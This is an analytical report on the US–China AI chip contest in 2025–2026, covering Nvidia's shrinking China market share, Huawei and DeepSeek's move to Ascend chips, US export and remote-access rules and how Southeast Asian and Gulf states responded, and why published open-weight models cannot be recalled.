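Two estimates of Nvidia's 2025 sales in China are hard to reconcile. Bernstein put them at about $8.2 billion, and IDC counted 2.2 million chips. That works out to about $3,700 a chip, much less than a data-centre GPU sells for. IDC may be counting cheaper cards, or chips that reached China without a licence and that Bernstein leaves out.

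The figures for 2026 conflict more clearly. IDC counted 678,000 Nvidia chips in China in the first half, 44 per cent fewer than a year earlier, according to China Money Network's *Huawei Gains Ground in China’s AI Chip Market, Nvidia’s Share Falls* (2026). But Huang said in May that Nvidia's share was zero, and Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* says that Nvidia officially shipped no new AI chips to Chinese customers in the same six months.

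Forecasts have also been unreliable. In December 2025 the research firm TrendForce expected Chinese makers to take about half of the country's high-end market in 2026, and within months it had raised this to nearly 90 per cent. Bernstein estimated that Nvidia's sales in China would be about $2 billion for the whole of 2026, but Nvidia exceeded that in the quarter to October alone. Every source shows Nvidia's share falling, but its true share in 2026 could be anywhere from a tenth to a third.

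Official sales figures also leave out chips that arrive illegally. In *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), the research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that China has obtained restricted Nvidia chips with a combined power draw of more than 1.5 gigawatts. That would be roughly a million chips if all were H100s and each drew 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling. Part of the evidence is that China records 75 times as much server trade from Taiwan as Taiwan records to China. Some gap is normal because China records where goods were made and Taiwan records where it sends them, and the figures include ordinary servers. But servers arriving through Malaysia and Indonesia cost $350,000 to $450,000 on average, which suggests they are AI equipment. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate on 3 December that some of the company's chips had probably been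 diverted to China.

Chinese companies also rent American chips in other countries. *Chip-Exportkontrollen* (2026) reports an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that these rented chips supply about 23 per cent of China's AI computing power. China's use of American chips has therefore fallen less than its official purchases have.

### What Huawei can make

Huawei shipped about 812,000 Ascend chips in 2025. If IDC's percentages for early 2026 refer to units, it shipped about 560,000 more in the first half of that year, well above the 2025 pace. But Epoch AI, a research institute, credits Huawei with only 3 per cent of the world's supply of AI chips and Nvidia with nearly two-thirds, according to HeadTopics' *Trump Orders Nvidia Board to Reinstate Jensen Huang as CEO*.

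Manufacturing is the main obstacle. Huawei relies on SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, which cannot buy the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits. SMIC instead uses older machines to print each fine layer in several passes, which takes longer and makes errors more likely. The Asia Society article estimates that SMIC's most advanced process costs 40 to 50 per cent more than the equivalent at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's chips, and that its yield, the proportion of chips that work, is about a third of TSMC's. If the cost estimate is per silicon wafer, each working chip costs more than four times as much. These estimates are second-hand, as neither Huawei nor SMIC publishes its yields. Chinese makers are also short of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside an AI processor, and of the packaging that joins the two.

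China's chips are catching up with older American ones. A July 2026 comparison by the Taiwanese financial journalist 莊, *《經濟學人》輝達中國市占跌至8%*, gives Huawei's published figures for the Ascend 950PR. The chip can perform 1.56 quadrillion calculations a second in 4-bit arithmetic, about 2.8 times the H20's figure, and 1 quadrillion in 8-bit arithmetic. Nvidia's H100, launched in 2022, manages about twice as many in 8-bit. The article reports a larger lead for the H100 because it uses a peak figure that applies only when the chip can skip half of the numbers. Without that shortcut, Nvidia's newer B200 is nearly six times as fast as the 950PR in 4-bit arithmetic. The 950PR looks adequate for running finished models, but training a large one would take many more of these chips.

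Chinese laboratories tend to name computing power as their main constraint. DeepSeek and Zhipu, another leading developer, have both called it their biggest challenge. After Zhipu released its GLM 4.7 model in December 2025, demand overwhelmed its servers, and it cut new registrations for its coding service to 20 per cent of the previous daily number. Several laboratories now take a year or more between releases instead of six months, according to *Chip-Exportkontrollen*. Smuggled servers with Nvidia's B300 chips sell for about $1 million each, far above the usual price. Laboratories have an interest in stressing a shortage that excuses weak results, but turning away paying customers loses revenue, so Zhipu's limit on registrations is good evidence that the shortage is real.

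Bernstein estimates that Chinese chipmakers can meet about 39 per cent of domestic demand in 2026. Huawei can probably sell nearly every chip it makes, so H200 sales this year would mostly have added to China's computing power, as CNAS and the Asia Society article argue. But Bernstein expects Chinese supply to overtake demand in 2028. Huawei would then have to compete for customers, and it would matter a great deal how many Chinese engineers had already learned to program its chips. H200 sales in 2026 could still have slowed that learning.

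### DeepSeek's move towards Huawei

DeepSeek is moving away from Nvidia in stages. In September 2025, CNAS said the company relied on American chips to train its models but was adapting the finished models to run on Chinese chips.

By then DeepSeek had already changed how its models store numbers. Its V3.1 model, released in August 2025, used a format the company said was made for the next generation of Chinese chips. To save memory, models store each number in only a few bits, and each block of numbers shares a scaling factor. In DeepSeek's format the scaling factor is always a power of two, so a chip can apply it by adjusting an exponent, which is simpler than a full multiplication. Nvidia's recent chips can handle this kind of scaling too, so the format made Chinese chips easier to use without shutting out American ones. In 2026, Chinese chipmakers had software ready on the day DeepSeek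 released a new model, so their customers didn't have to wait for someone to adapt it.

On 30 September 2026, DeepSeek announced that it had worked with Huawei on programming tools for the Ascend chips and was giving them away, as AsiaOne's *DeepSeek partners with Huawei to develop chip programming tools* (2026) reports. One of them is TileLang, a language for writing kernels that run on different makers' chips, which now supports the Ascend 950 directly. DeepSeek also released ready-made kernels for matrix multiplication and a library that moves data between chips, both for training models and for running finished ones.

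Exame's *DeepSeek ajuda Huawei a desenhar chips* (2026) notes that TileLang replaces only part of CUDA. It adds that DeepSeek measured its data-moving library on a hand-tuned experimental system, and that a fast component does not guarantee that a whole model will train quickly.

In October, The Information's *How DeepSeek Is Shaping Huawei’s AI Chips* reported that DeepSeek was also helping to design the chips, citing two people familiar with the matter. Huawei engineers reportedly work in DeepSeek's offices and take suggestions on how future processors should calculate and exchange data. DeepSeek hopes to start training on the Ascend 950DT at the end of 2026. It also plans to install at least 160,000 of these chips in a data centre in Inner Mongolia, according to Bloomberg reporting summarised in DonanımHaber's *DeepSeek, Huawei'nin yeni yapay zekâ çiplerini tasarlamasına yardımcı oluyor*.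 That is about a fifth of the number of Ascend chips Huawei shipped in 2025. Huawei has brought its next chip, the Ascend 960DT, forward by nine months to early 2027.

The free tools may matter more than DeepSeek's own purchases. DeepSeek has done much of the difficult programming, so the next Chinese laboratory can switch with less work, and each one that switches has a reason to improve the shared code. The Business Times' *DeepSeek and Huawei take aim at Nvidia’s formidable moat* calls the tools a bridge for companies that still use American hardware. Companies could also use them to move back to Nvidia, because code in TileLang runs on its chips too. Joint chip design would be harder to reverse. If DeepSeek designs its models around Huawei's Ascend chips and Huawei designs the chips around those models, DeepSeek could come to depend on Huawei much as it did on Nvidia.

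### What would have happened without the controls?

Nvidia's share fell after the controls, but that alone doesn't show the controls caused the fall. Beijing had been funding chipmakers since 2014 and would have continued even without the controls. To know the controls' effect, we would need to compare China in 2026 with a China that had kept buying freely, which nobody can observe.

The timing partly supports those who blame the controls. After eight years of the self-sufficiency policy, Nvidia still had about 95 per cent of the market by Huang's account. Bernstein put the Chinese makers' share at 17 per cent in 2023, and IDC put it at 41 per cent in 2025. Neowin's *Nvidia may lose more market share in China if export restrictions persist* quotes Bernstein as saying the controls created "a unique opportunity" for Chinese chipmakers, who no longer had to compete with the best foreign products.

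However, the comparison with the years before 2022 is unfair. Huawei was weak when the chip controls began partly because Washington had cut it off from TSMC in 2020. Demand for AI chips was also much smaller before ChatGPT appeared at the end of 2022, so a government that wanted its own supply would have had a stronger reason to pay for it from 2023 on, even without controls.

The controls also combine two policies with opposing effects on Huawei. Limits on Nvidia's sales gave Huawei customers, while limits on chipmaking machines made it harder for Huawei to serve them. Brookings mostly discusses the limits on sales, and the Asia Society article relies heavily on the manufacturing problems, so both can be right about the part they describe. Allowing chip sales while still restricting the machines would test the Brookings argument more directly than anything Washington did before December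 2025.

The closest thing to such a test came in 2026, when Washington allowed H200 sales and Beijing kept most of the chips out even though Chinese companies wanted them. The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026) reports that Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, said China had largely refused deliveries before Nvidia stopped them. Beijing can evidently hold down Nvidia's share without an American ban. But the earlier bans may have led to that refusal by showing how suddenly Washington could cut off supply. The controls probably brought forward a change that Beijing wanted anyway, though the available figures don't show whether they did so by two years or ten.

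### Would lifting the controls bring Nvidia's customers back?

Lifting the controls would probably bring back some of Nvidia's customers but not restore its old market share. Even in its more favourable forecast for 2026, with the H200 on sale, Bernstein expected Nvidia to have 30–35 per cent of the market and Huawei 45–48 per cent. Nvidia's forecast share was below its 2025 share and about half its 2024 share.

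Chinese companies still want Nvidia's chips. In August, Liu reported in *Nvidia Plots China Comeback With New AI Chip* that several had already ordered a chip that Nvidia was tailoring for China and planned to ship in small numbers by the end of 2026. Most Chinese companies also still have engineers who know CUDA. But Beijing would have to let the chips in, and it has less reason to do so as Chinese production grows. A full reopening would therefore win back more customers in 2027 than in 2029, if Bernstein is right about when the shortage ends.

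Repeated reversals in export policy also make Nvidia's chips less valuable to a Chinese buyer, however good they are. A company that orders a cluster today expects to expand it for years and to hire engineers who can program it, so it needs to know whether it can buy more chips later.

Suppose that Nvidia's chips save a company $30 million a year compared with Huawei's, and that an unexpected cut-off would cost it $120 million in delays and hurried software rewriting. Relying on Nvidia then makes sense only if the chance of a cut-off in any year is below 25 per cent. In fact, Washington tightened the rules in 2022, 2023 and 2025, and in 2026 Beijing held up the H200 before Nvidia stopped shipping it. If the company had already prepared its software for Huawei's chips, and a cut-off would therefore cost it only $40 million, buying from Nvidia would make sense up to a 75 per cent chance, before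 counting the cost of the preparation.

Some leading Chinese laboratories reportedly do something similar when they build training clusters of 10,000 chips or more, running Huawei's chips in one section and Nvidia chips from unofficial channels in another. They no longer need to count on the next delivery of Nvidia chips, so they can keep buying them whenever they are available.

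## What do American chips commit other countries to?

Most countries have no domestic AI chipmaker comparable to China's Huawei. Feldgoise, Dohmen and Bresnick (2026) point out in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* that American companies design nearly all the AI chips in the world's data centres, and that China cannot make enough advanced ones even for its own companies. A country that wants large AI data centres therefore has to buy or rent American chips, and the US government attaches conditions to them. It has changed those conditions repeatedly since January 2025, and a buyer has to follow the latest version for as long as it wants more chips. Using the chips commits a country much less to American models, because the chips run Chinese models just as well.

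### Caps on chips by country

In January 2025, days before President Biden left office, the US Commerce Department's export-control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), published the AI Diffusion Rule. According to Wiley Rein's *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework For AI* (2025), the rule's stated goal was to keep advanced AI models from malicious actors while giving trustworthy foreign buyers access to American models and large clusters of chips.

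The rule sorted countries into three groups. Eighteen allies, including Japan, Germany and the United Kingdom, could buy unlimited chips. China and the other countries under American arms embargoes could expect a refusal. Every other country got a default cap of 790 million units of total processing performance (TPP), according to Mondaq's *US Department Of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* (2025). A government could get up to twice as much by making security commitments to Washington.

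American chip controls measure computing power in TPP, the number of operations a chip can perform each second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100 can perform about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second without skipping zeros, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8, or 15,832. The default cap was therefore equivalent to about 50,000 H100s per country.

Large cloud companies could avoid applying for each shipment if they accepted limits on where they put their chips. According to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025), they had to keep at least 75 per cent of their controlled chips in the United States and certain allied countries, and could put no more than 7 per cent in any one other country. A company with a million controlled chips could have placed 250,000 of them outside the United States and those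 allies, but would have needed at least four countries to do so, with no more than 70,000 in each.

The effects of these limits could have outlasted the chips. Data-centre buildings and power supplies stay useful for longer, so a country that gets the first large clusters has a head start in attracting the next ones. If the limits had stayed in force for a few years, most of the largest clusters would probably have remained in the United States and allied countries even after Washington lifted the limits.

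Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule. That month, amid protests from industry and allied governments, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, so the caps never affected where anyone built data centres. Southeast Asia kept building them, and Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand regularly appeared in lists of the ten largest importers of AI chips, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026).

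### Packages from chips to applications

The Trump administration planned to sell more American AI technology abroad. In July 2025, the president signed Executive Order 14320, which set up the American AI Exports Program to spread this technology and make other countries less dependent on China's. CyberScoop quotes a related aim, that the world should adopt American "technologies, standards, and governance models".

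Under the American AI Exports Program, a group of companies assembles a package of five layers: chips and servers, data systems, AI models, security, and applications for fields such as health or education. An American company must lead the group. Mondaq's *U.S. Commerce Department Invites Proposals For American AI Exports Program* (2026) explains that the package must exclude Chinese technology from all its key layers, and that Americans must own at least 51 per cent of the company that supplies the model. A package meets the test for American content if at least 51 per cent of the hardware's value comes from the United States.

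American diplomats then offer foreign governments and companies a menu of the approved packages. The sellers get introductions to foreign officials, faster reviews of their export licences and priority for federal financing.

A complete package could be harder for a buyer to replace than chips alone. A health ministry that bought its chips, model and patient-records application separately can replace the model without changing the rest. If one group of companies built all three to work together, replacing the model may also require the ministry to retest the application and the security system, so it is more likely to keep a model it no longer likes.

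Companies submitted 78 applications between April and June 2026, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion* (2026). On 16 November the Commerce Department approved the first 33 groups under the program's new name, the American SI ("Super Intelligence") Exports Program. Free Press Journal's *Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake Among Firms Led By Indian American CEOs* counts 19 companies leading these groups, because several lead more than one. It also reports that approval brings help with selling but no export contract, so the 33 packages still need buyers.

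Salesforce, an American maker of business software, leads one of the groups. *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (Stan, 2026) describes the company's package, which runs on American cloud infrastructure and includes software for managing the customer's data. The package's AI agents can use Salesforce's own models or other companies'. A buyer could therefore change the model fairly easily, but moving its data and working procedures out of Salesforce's software would be much harder. If this package is typical, buyers will be tied more to the data and application layers than to the model.

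Critics doubt that the programme changes much. In June, Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), in *It’s Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, urged the administration to use the programme as a tool of foreign policy and not to approve deals that companies would pursue anyway. Salesforce says governments in more than 30 countries already use its technology, so it could probably make some future sales without the programme. The Commerce Department, however, asked applicants to name their foreign competitors in each target market, and said it would favour markets where American support could determine whether buyers chose American or Chinese suppliers. Whether this selection worked will not be clear until there are actual sales.

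Since 30 November companies have also been able to apply for help with a single deal, and they need to supply only the layers that the deal requires. That should make the programme easier to use, but it also makes exports of the whole stack less likely, because a buyer can now ask for the chips alone.

### The rule of 16 November 2026

On the day it approved the packages, the Commerce Department also tightened its control over chips outside the United States. Chinese companies were renting chips there that they could not buy. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had earlier advised that its rules did not cover providing computing power, because this was a service and nothing was shipped to the customer. Its interim rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, issued on 16 November and in force since 19 November, reversed that position.

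The rule first requires companies to get a licence to supply advanced AI chips, or servers that contain them, to any data centre in the world that they know will provide more than 12 million TPP of computing power to Chinese companies. A company counts as Chinese if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in China. The rule treats companies with headquarters in Macau and 21 other countries under American arms embargoes, such as Russia and Iran, in the same way.

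Sellers can't avoid the rule by not asking questions. BIS expects them to keep records of how a data centre checks who owns its customers. If an operator doesn't provide enough information, that is a warning sign the seller must resolve before shipping (National Law Review, 2026).

The threshold works out as follows for two of Nvidia's chips, using Nvidia's published speeds.

| | H100 or H200 | B200 |
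|---|---|---|
| 8-bit operations a second | 1,979 trillion | 4,500 trillion |
| TPP per chip (operations × 8 bits) | 15,832 | 36,000 |
| Chips needed to exceed 12 million TPP | 758 | 334 |

The Vanguard USA, citing the news site TechCrunch, reports a similar figure of about 750 H100s or H200s. 758 H100s at 1.5 kilowatts each would draw about 1.1 megawatts, which is little for a modern AI data centre.

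WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) also calls the threshold low, noting that the Diffusion Rule would have let companies export more than twice as much without a licence. But the Diffusion Rule limited what one customer could receive in a year, to 26.9 million TPP or about 1,700 H100s, whereas the new threshold applies to the computing power that Chinese companies can use at a data centre at any time.

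BIS set the threshold in total processing performance (TPP), so it will become stricter as chips improve unless BIS raises it. If Nvidia's best chip reaches four times the B200's TPP, 84 of them would exceed the threshold.

An operator can't avoid the threshold by splitting a customer's chips between data centres that share work. Two linked data centres with 500 H100s each for Chinese customers provide 15.8 million TPP together, which is over the limit. If they are not linked, each provides 7.9 million and stays under it. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) advises operators to consider whether to separate the computing power that serves Chinese customers from the rest.

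The rule also applies to chips already in place. Suppose a data centre in Thailand imported 2,000 H100s for local customers and now wants to rent 1,000 of them to a Chinese company. BIS treats this change of use as a new transfer of the chips, so the operator needs a licence even though the chips never move, and even if another company imported them. If the supplier files a report with BIS, the rule exempts computing power used only for systems that recommend products or content, such as those of online shops and social media companies. Systems that generate new content do not qualify.

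Data centres already providing this much computing power to Chinese companies have 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. If they carry on without one, they face "future export restrictions". Their existing chips would keep running, but they might not be able to buy new ones. The threat matters most to operators that plan to expand. A company that earns $30 million a year from a Chinese customer and expects $100 million a year from its next cluster will probably give up the customer. A company with no plans to buy more chips has less to lose, apart from any legal penalty.

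Part of the rule may not survive a challenge in court. WilmerHale doubts that BIS has the authority to regulate computing services, because the agency supported a bill that would have granted this power and Congress has not passed it. BIS also claims that some of these arrangements have been illegal since 2023, for instance where a Chinese company uses more than half of a data centre's computing power. Morrison Foerster calls the agency's claims about past deals contestable. BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027 and could still change the rule.

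Sellers now need a licence to ship advanced AI chips for any purpose to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that chips will reach forbidden buyers. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) notes that the Commerce Secretary can add more countries. BIS decides each case separately and considers how well the country enforces its own export controls. Buyers with headquarters in the United States are exempt from this requirement if the supplier reports the shipments every month.

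That exemption may do more for American cloud companies than the export packages do. Garekar (2026) observes in *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports* that it creates two tiers of operators in Singapore. Amazon, Microsoft and Google can bring in chips without a licence, while local companies have to apply and wait. A Singaporean business that needs computing power next month may rent it from one of the American companies. It gets the same chips but loses access to them if the American company ends the service.

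Finally, the rule formally abolished the Diffusion Rule, including its country groups, its caps and its control on the weights of closed models. But BIS kept one important part, which extended American authority to advanced AI chips made abroad with American technology, wherever they go. Nvidia's chips are made in Taiwan, so much of Washington's control over shipments between other countries depends on this authority.

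### How Malaysia and Singapore responded

Malaysia has the most to lose in Southeast Asia, according to the Malaysian bank CIMB. CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* reports that the country has attracted nearly US$100 billion of data-centre investment since 2021 and has approved 117 projects. Two days after the rule came out, Trade Minister Johari Abdul Ghani told operators to comply. Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* quotes him as saying, "Whoever is willing to comply, comply, then you can buy the chip." He also said he had seen no documents showing that data-centre tenants had re-exported chips.

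Malaysia's second finance minister, Amir Hamzah Azizan, likewise promised compliance on 25 November and played down the economic cost. CIMB's worst case, reported in the Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls*, gives him some support. If data centres suffered six months of disruption and a quarter of the capacity under construction came late, Malaysia's growth in 2027 would be 0.19 percentage points lower. The economy had grown by 5.5 per cent in the third quarter of 2026.

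Malaysia's dependence looks greater when measured by investment. Data-centre and cloud projects made up RM123.5 billion, or about 35 per cent, of the RM350.4 billion of investment the country approved in the first nine months of 2026. Developers, landowners and power companies stand to gain from these projects, so they have reason to press the government to maintain the supply of chips, as Hirschman's account of trade and power would predict.

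On 1 December, Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim was less accommodating, accepting the rule for American firms but rejecting limits on investors from elsewhere (The Straits Times, *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms*, 2026). His position seems hard to put into practice, because even if Malaysia welcomes a Chinese investor, it can't make Nvidia ship chips to that investor without a licence.

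Malaysia is also changing its own laws. Johari plans to require data centres to disclose how much electricity they use and how many controlled chips they import, and the government hopes to put a data-centre bill before parliament in 2027. For now it doesn't know how many Chinese customers its data centres have. The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026) quotes an analyst who says operators never had to disclose this before, and companies that provide only the building and power may not know who ultimately uses the chips. Once Malaysia has a chip register and officials to run it, both could easily outlast the American rule and the chips it covers.

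Singapore's government said it was studying the rule, talking to affected companies and exploring with Washington how Singaporean firms could keep "trusted access" to chips. It has another reason to cooperate, because the rule includes a warning that the United States may restrict imports from countries that tolerate evasion. Neither government has proposed turning to Chinese chips.

### The Gulf agreements

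The Gulf states have needed licences for American AI chips since 2023, which has let the American government set conditions deal by deal. In May 2025 the United States and the United Arab Emirates announced a campus in Abu Dhabi with room for 5 gigawatts of data centres. G42, an Emirati technology group, was to build the campus, and American companies were to run the data centres and sell cloud services from them. Reuters reported a preliminary plan to let the Emirates import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year, with a fifth going to G42 and the rest to American companies.

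The first approvals were much smaller. In November 2025 the Commerce Department allowed G42 and the Saudi state-owned company Humain each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips if they met security and reporting requirements. G42's allowance was about a third of its share for one year under the reported plan, and the chips had yet to be delivered. Microsoft said that month that it already had the equivalent of 21,500 of Nvidia's older A100 chips in the Emirates, under its own licences.

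Who operates the chips matters as much as how many arrive. If relations broke down, G42 could keep running the chips it owned until they became outdated. An American cloud company could end its service the same day, leaving the Emirates with buildings and power stations but no computing power. But the Emirates would have some leverage, because an American company can't move a data centre out of Abu Dhabi and would lose whatever it had spent there.

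### Do the chips bring American models with them?

So far, American chips do not commit other countries to American AI models. Feldgoise, Dohmen and Bresnick found at least 16 providers with headquarters outside China offering DeepSeek's latest model, including Amazon through its Bedrock service. American companies such as Together AI, Baseten and Fireworks run Chinese models for customers on American chips, and Nvidia publishes resources to help them do it. A customer in Brazil can therefore use a Chinese model through a Californian company, on an Nvidia chip in an American-owned data centre.

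This works because a provider can run an open-weight Chinese model in vLLM or similar software, alongside the American models it already offers. Nvidia benefits too, whichever country the model comes from, because every good model that runs well on its chips gives people another reason to buy them. Complementary products helped DOS in the same way.

The November rule doesn't affect most of this business. It controls computing power supplied to Chinese companies, and an American provider that serves a Chinese model to a Brazilian customer isn't supplying computing power to a Chinese company. The rule would affect DeepSeek if it rented a large cluster in Malaysia and served the model from there. The rule may therefore lead Chinese developers to rely more on foreign providers to reach foreign users.

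Feldgoise and his co-authors see this as a contradiction in American policy, because chip exports help Chinese models compete with American ones. Wider use of Chinese models gives China influence, particularly in poorer countries, and can earn their developers money. Moonshot AI, for example, requires companies that serve its Kimi K3 model to negotiate terms with it if their annual sales exceed $20 million. However, the number of providers is weak evidence of how many people use the models. Adding another open-weight model costs a provider little, so it may list one that few customers choose.

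Chips and cloud services may well give Washington enough leverage anyway. Amazon, Microsoft and Google control more than half of the cloud market. A Brazilian company that uses DeepSeek's model through Amazon would lose access if Amazon withdrew the model, but DeepSeek couldn't cut the company off, because Amazon has its own copy of the weights. If the aim is to be able to deny an opponent computing power, it matters little which model runs on the chips. But the executive order had broader goals, and chip sales alone won't lead other countries to adopt American models or standards.

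The larger risk for Washington is that Chinese models could eventually help customers leave American chips. Because DeepSeek has worked with Huawei, a provider that has built its business on DeepSeek's models would have much less code to rewrite when switching to Huawei's chips, if Huawei had any to export. A company that relies on a closed American model could not switch in this way, because it can run the model only where the owner allows.

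That could matter from about 2028, when Bernstein expects Chinese chip production to overtake demand at home. Buyers would still have to worry about American law, because BIS warned in May 2025 that using Ascend chips risks violating its rules (Mondaq, *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*, 2025). A Malaysian operator that tried a few thousand of them could therefore put its next Nvidia delivery at risk, so it would first need to be fairly sure of Huawei's supply.

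## What can and cannot be undone after an open-weight release?

Nobody can stop people from using a model they have already downloaded, whereas Washington can still stop the next shipment of chips. On 27 July 2026 the Chinese developer Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3 on Hugging Face, the main public website for sharing AI models. Moonshot can't take those weights back, but it can still choose what to publish next and on what terms, which matters to any user who needs to keep up with competitors.

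### Why nobody can recall published weights

A model's weights are a set of files, and every copy works as well as the original. If Moonshot deleted Kimi K3 from its Hugging Face page, new users could no longer download it there, but anyone with a copy could keep running it or upload it to another site. On the day of the release, seven providers were already offering the model through OpenRouter, an American service that passes users' requests to many models, according to Willison's *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (2026).

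A publisher keeps little control over model weights once it shares them, as happened with Meta's first Llama model in early 2023. Meta gave the weights only to approved researchers, but within about a week someone had posted them for anyone to download. The model kept circulating even after Meta asked websites to take copies down.

People also make derivatives of a published model by training it further, merging it with another model or compressing it. A derivative usually contains its own full set of weights, so it keeps working if the original model's page disappears. Its maker can rename it and does not have to say what it came from.

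A publisher has few legal means of undoing a release. Kimi K3's licence has no end date and no clause that lets Moonshot withdraw permission from users who follow its conditions. Moonshot could sue a user who broke them, but it would first have to identify that user.

Releasing a model's weights makes its faults as permanent as its strengths. When OpenAI corrects a closed model on its own servers, every user gets the new version. Moonshot can publish a corrected K3, but anyone who prefers the old one can keep it, including for harmful purposes. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites a finding by the UK's AI Security Institute that a few dozen training examples can remove a model's safeguards within minutes. DeepSeek cannot take a released model away from people who misuse it. In October 2026 the security company CrowdStrike said hackers had used a DeepSeek model against organisations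 in 14 countries.

Someone who keeps the file may still be unable to use it. Kimi K3 takes up 1.56 terabytes, and Nvidia's B200 chip has 180 gigabytes of memory, so a user needs at least nine of these chips just to hold the weights. Analysts quoted in Outlook Business' *China's Moonshot seeks revenue sharing deals with US tech giants* expect few users to run the model on their own machines. Most will use it through a cloud company, which can raise its price or stop offering it. Smaller models are much easier to keep using because people can run compressed versions on an ordinary computer.

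### What the publisher can still change

Meta has changed its release policy several times since that first Llama. It released Llama 2 for commercial use in July 2023, though companies with more than 700 million monthly users needed its permission. In April 2026 it followed Llama 4 with Muse Spark, but didn't release the weights. In August it released weights again, this time for Muse Glimmer. A company that had built on Llama could keep its copy throughout, but between April and August it couldn't count on Meta to release a better one.

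Moonshot moved in the opposite direction. Interconnected's *Kimi's Tightrope* recounts that the first Kimi model was closed and attracted so little interest that the company published the weights of later ones. Alibaba has recently become less open. Stan's (2026) *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* reports that the company launched its largest model, Qwen4-Max, on 16 November 2026 without publishing the weights. Alibaba promised to release smaller versions of the series soon.

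Licences can also change from one release to the next. The July 2025 licence for Kimi K2 required commercial products with more than 100 million monthly users or more than $20 million in monthly revenue to display the name "Kimi K2". The K3 licence, published on Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3* page, keeps this rule with the new name and adds one for companies that sell access to language models. If such a company and its affiliates together take in more than $20 million over any 12 months, it must reach a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 or its derivatives commercially. The limit counts all their revenue, including revenue unrelated to Kimi, so Interconnected expects the rule to cover almost every cloud company that resells models.

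A company's obligations to Moonshot depend on how it uses the model. A bank that runs K3 on its own machines for its own staff has none, whatever its size. A travel company that builds K3 into a booking assistant doesn't need an agreement either, but it must display the name if the assistant passes one of the two size limits. A cloud company that lets customers send K3 any prompts they like must negotiate an agreement. Neither rule applies to anyone who uses K3 through Moonshot or a partner it has certified.

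Moonshot can't impose these terms on earlier models. A cloud company that refuses to sign can go on selling Kimi K2 under the 2025 licence, but its customers will want K3, and later K4, so it will lose more business with each good release.

The new clause also reflects Moonshot's own needs. The company was so short of computing power that it paused new sign-ups after K3's launch. It therefore depends on other companies to serve the model, and it would like a share of what they earn. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek*, a brief on four Chinese model families, calls the long-term viability of the developers' commercial strategies uncertain. A developer that can't fund training with the revenue from an open model has a good reason to keep its next model's weights closed.

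Publishers can also make later models less capable in chosen areas. Ding and Anderson, in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*, report that in autumn 2026 Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot reduced the offensive hacking abilities of their latest models, including Kimi K3.1 Pro. Anyone who already had K3 still has a model without those reductions.

### China's proposed limits on exporting weights

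The Chinese government may soon have a say in what its developers publish. On 16 October 2026 its commerce and science ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies to a list of those that companies may not export, or may export only with a licence. As ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) explains, a developer would need a licence to export the weights of a large model that meets any one of these conditions:

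- Its training took at least 10²⁶ calculations.
- It has at least 2 trillion parameters.
- It ranks among the world's top ten on public measures such as performance, usage or safety.

No Chinese model released by then had come near the training threshold, and the largest had used about a fifth of that amount. Four of these models had more than 2 trillion parameters, including Kimi K3 with 2.8 trillion. The ranking condition could cover many more, because rankings disagree and a high place on one narrow measure might be enough to qualify.

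The draft rule exempts technology that is already public, so Kimi K3 stays available even though it exceeds the size limit. The exemption also gives developers a reason to publish large models before the rule takes effect. The draft also proposes an outright export ban on some AI systems, including those that can attack critical infrastructure.

The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) reports that the commerce ministry cites safety as the reason for the planned curbs and promises streamlined procedures, such as automatic licences, for open-source AI. Colville, in *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble*, asks whether this will mean extra paperwork or a new means of control. If officials see each release before the public does, they could approve nearly all of them and still stop the few models they care about.

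China's proposal to expand export controls had not become law by 3 December, when Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) was published. But companies have had to register exports of the listed technologies since 16 October. It isn't clear whether this includes publishing model weights. According to Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), it is unsettled which activities companies must register. ChinaTalk points out that the form includes a question about exports made without a contract, which could mean open releases.

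The draft may not be why Alibaba kept Qwen4-Max's weights closed. Alibaba launched the model a month after the draft, but Interconnected had reported in July that the company was already trying out a version of Qwen available only through its own cloud. Alibaba also has a commercial reason to keep a model closed, whatever the ministry decides, because doing so brings customers to that cloud.

If China does restrict later models, foreign users will feel the effects slowly. The models they already run will keep working but will fall behind as their competitors adopt better ones, and they can avoid even that if another developer publishes a model as good as the restricted ones. This gives Beijing some of the leverage Hirschman described, but much less than a supplier has when its customers depend on a service it provides daily.

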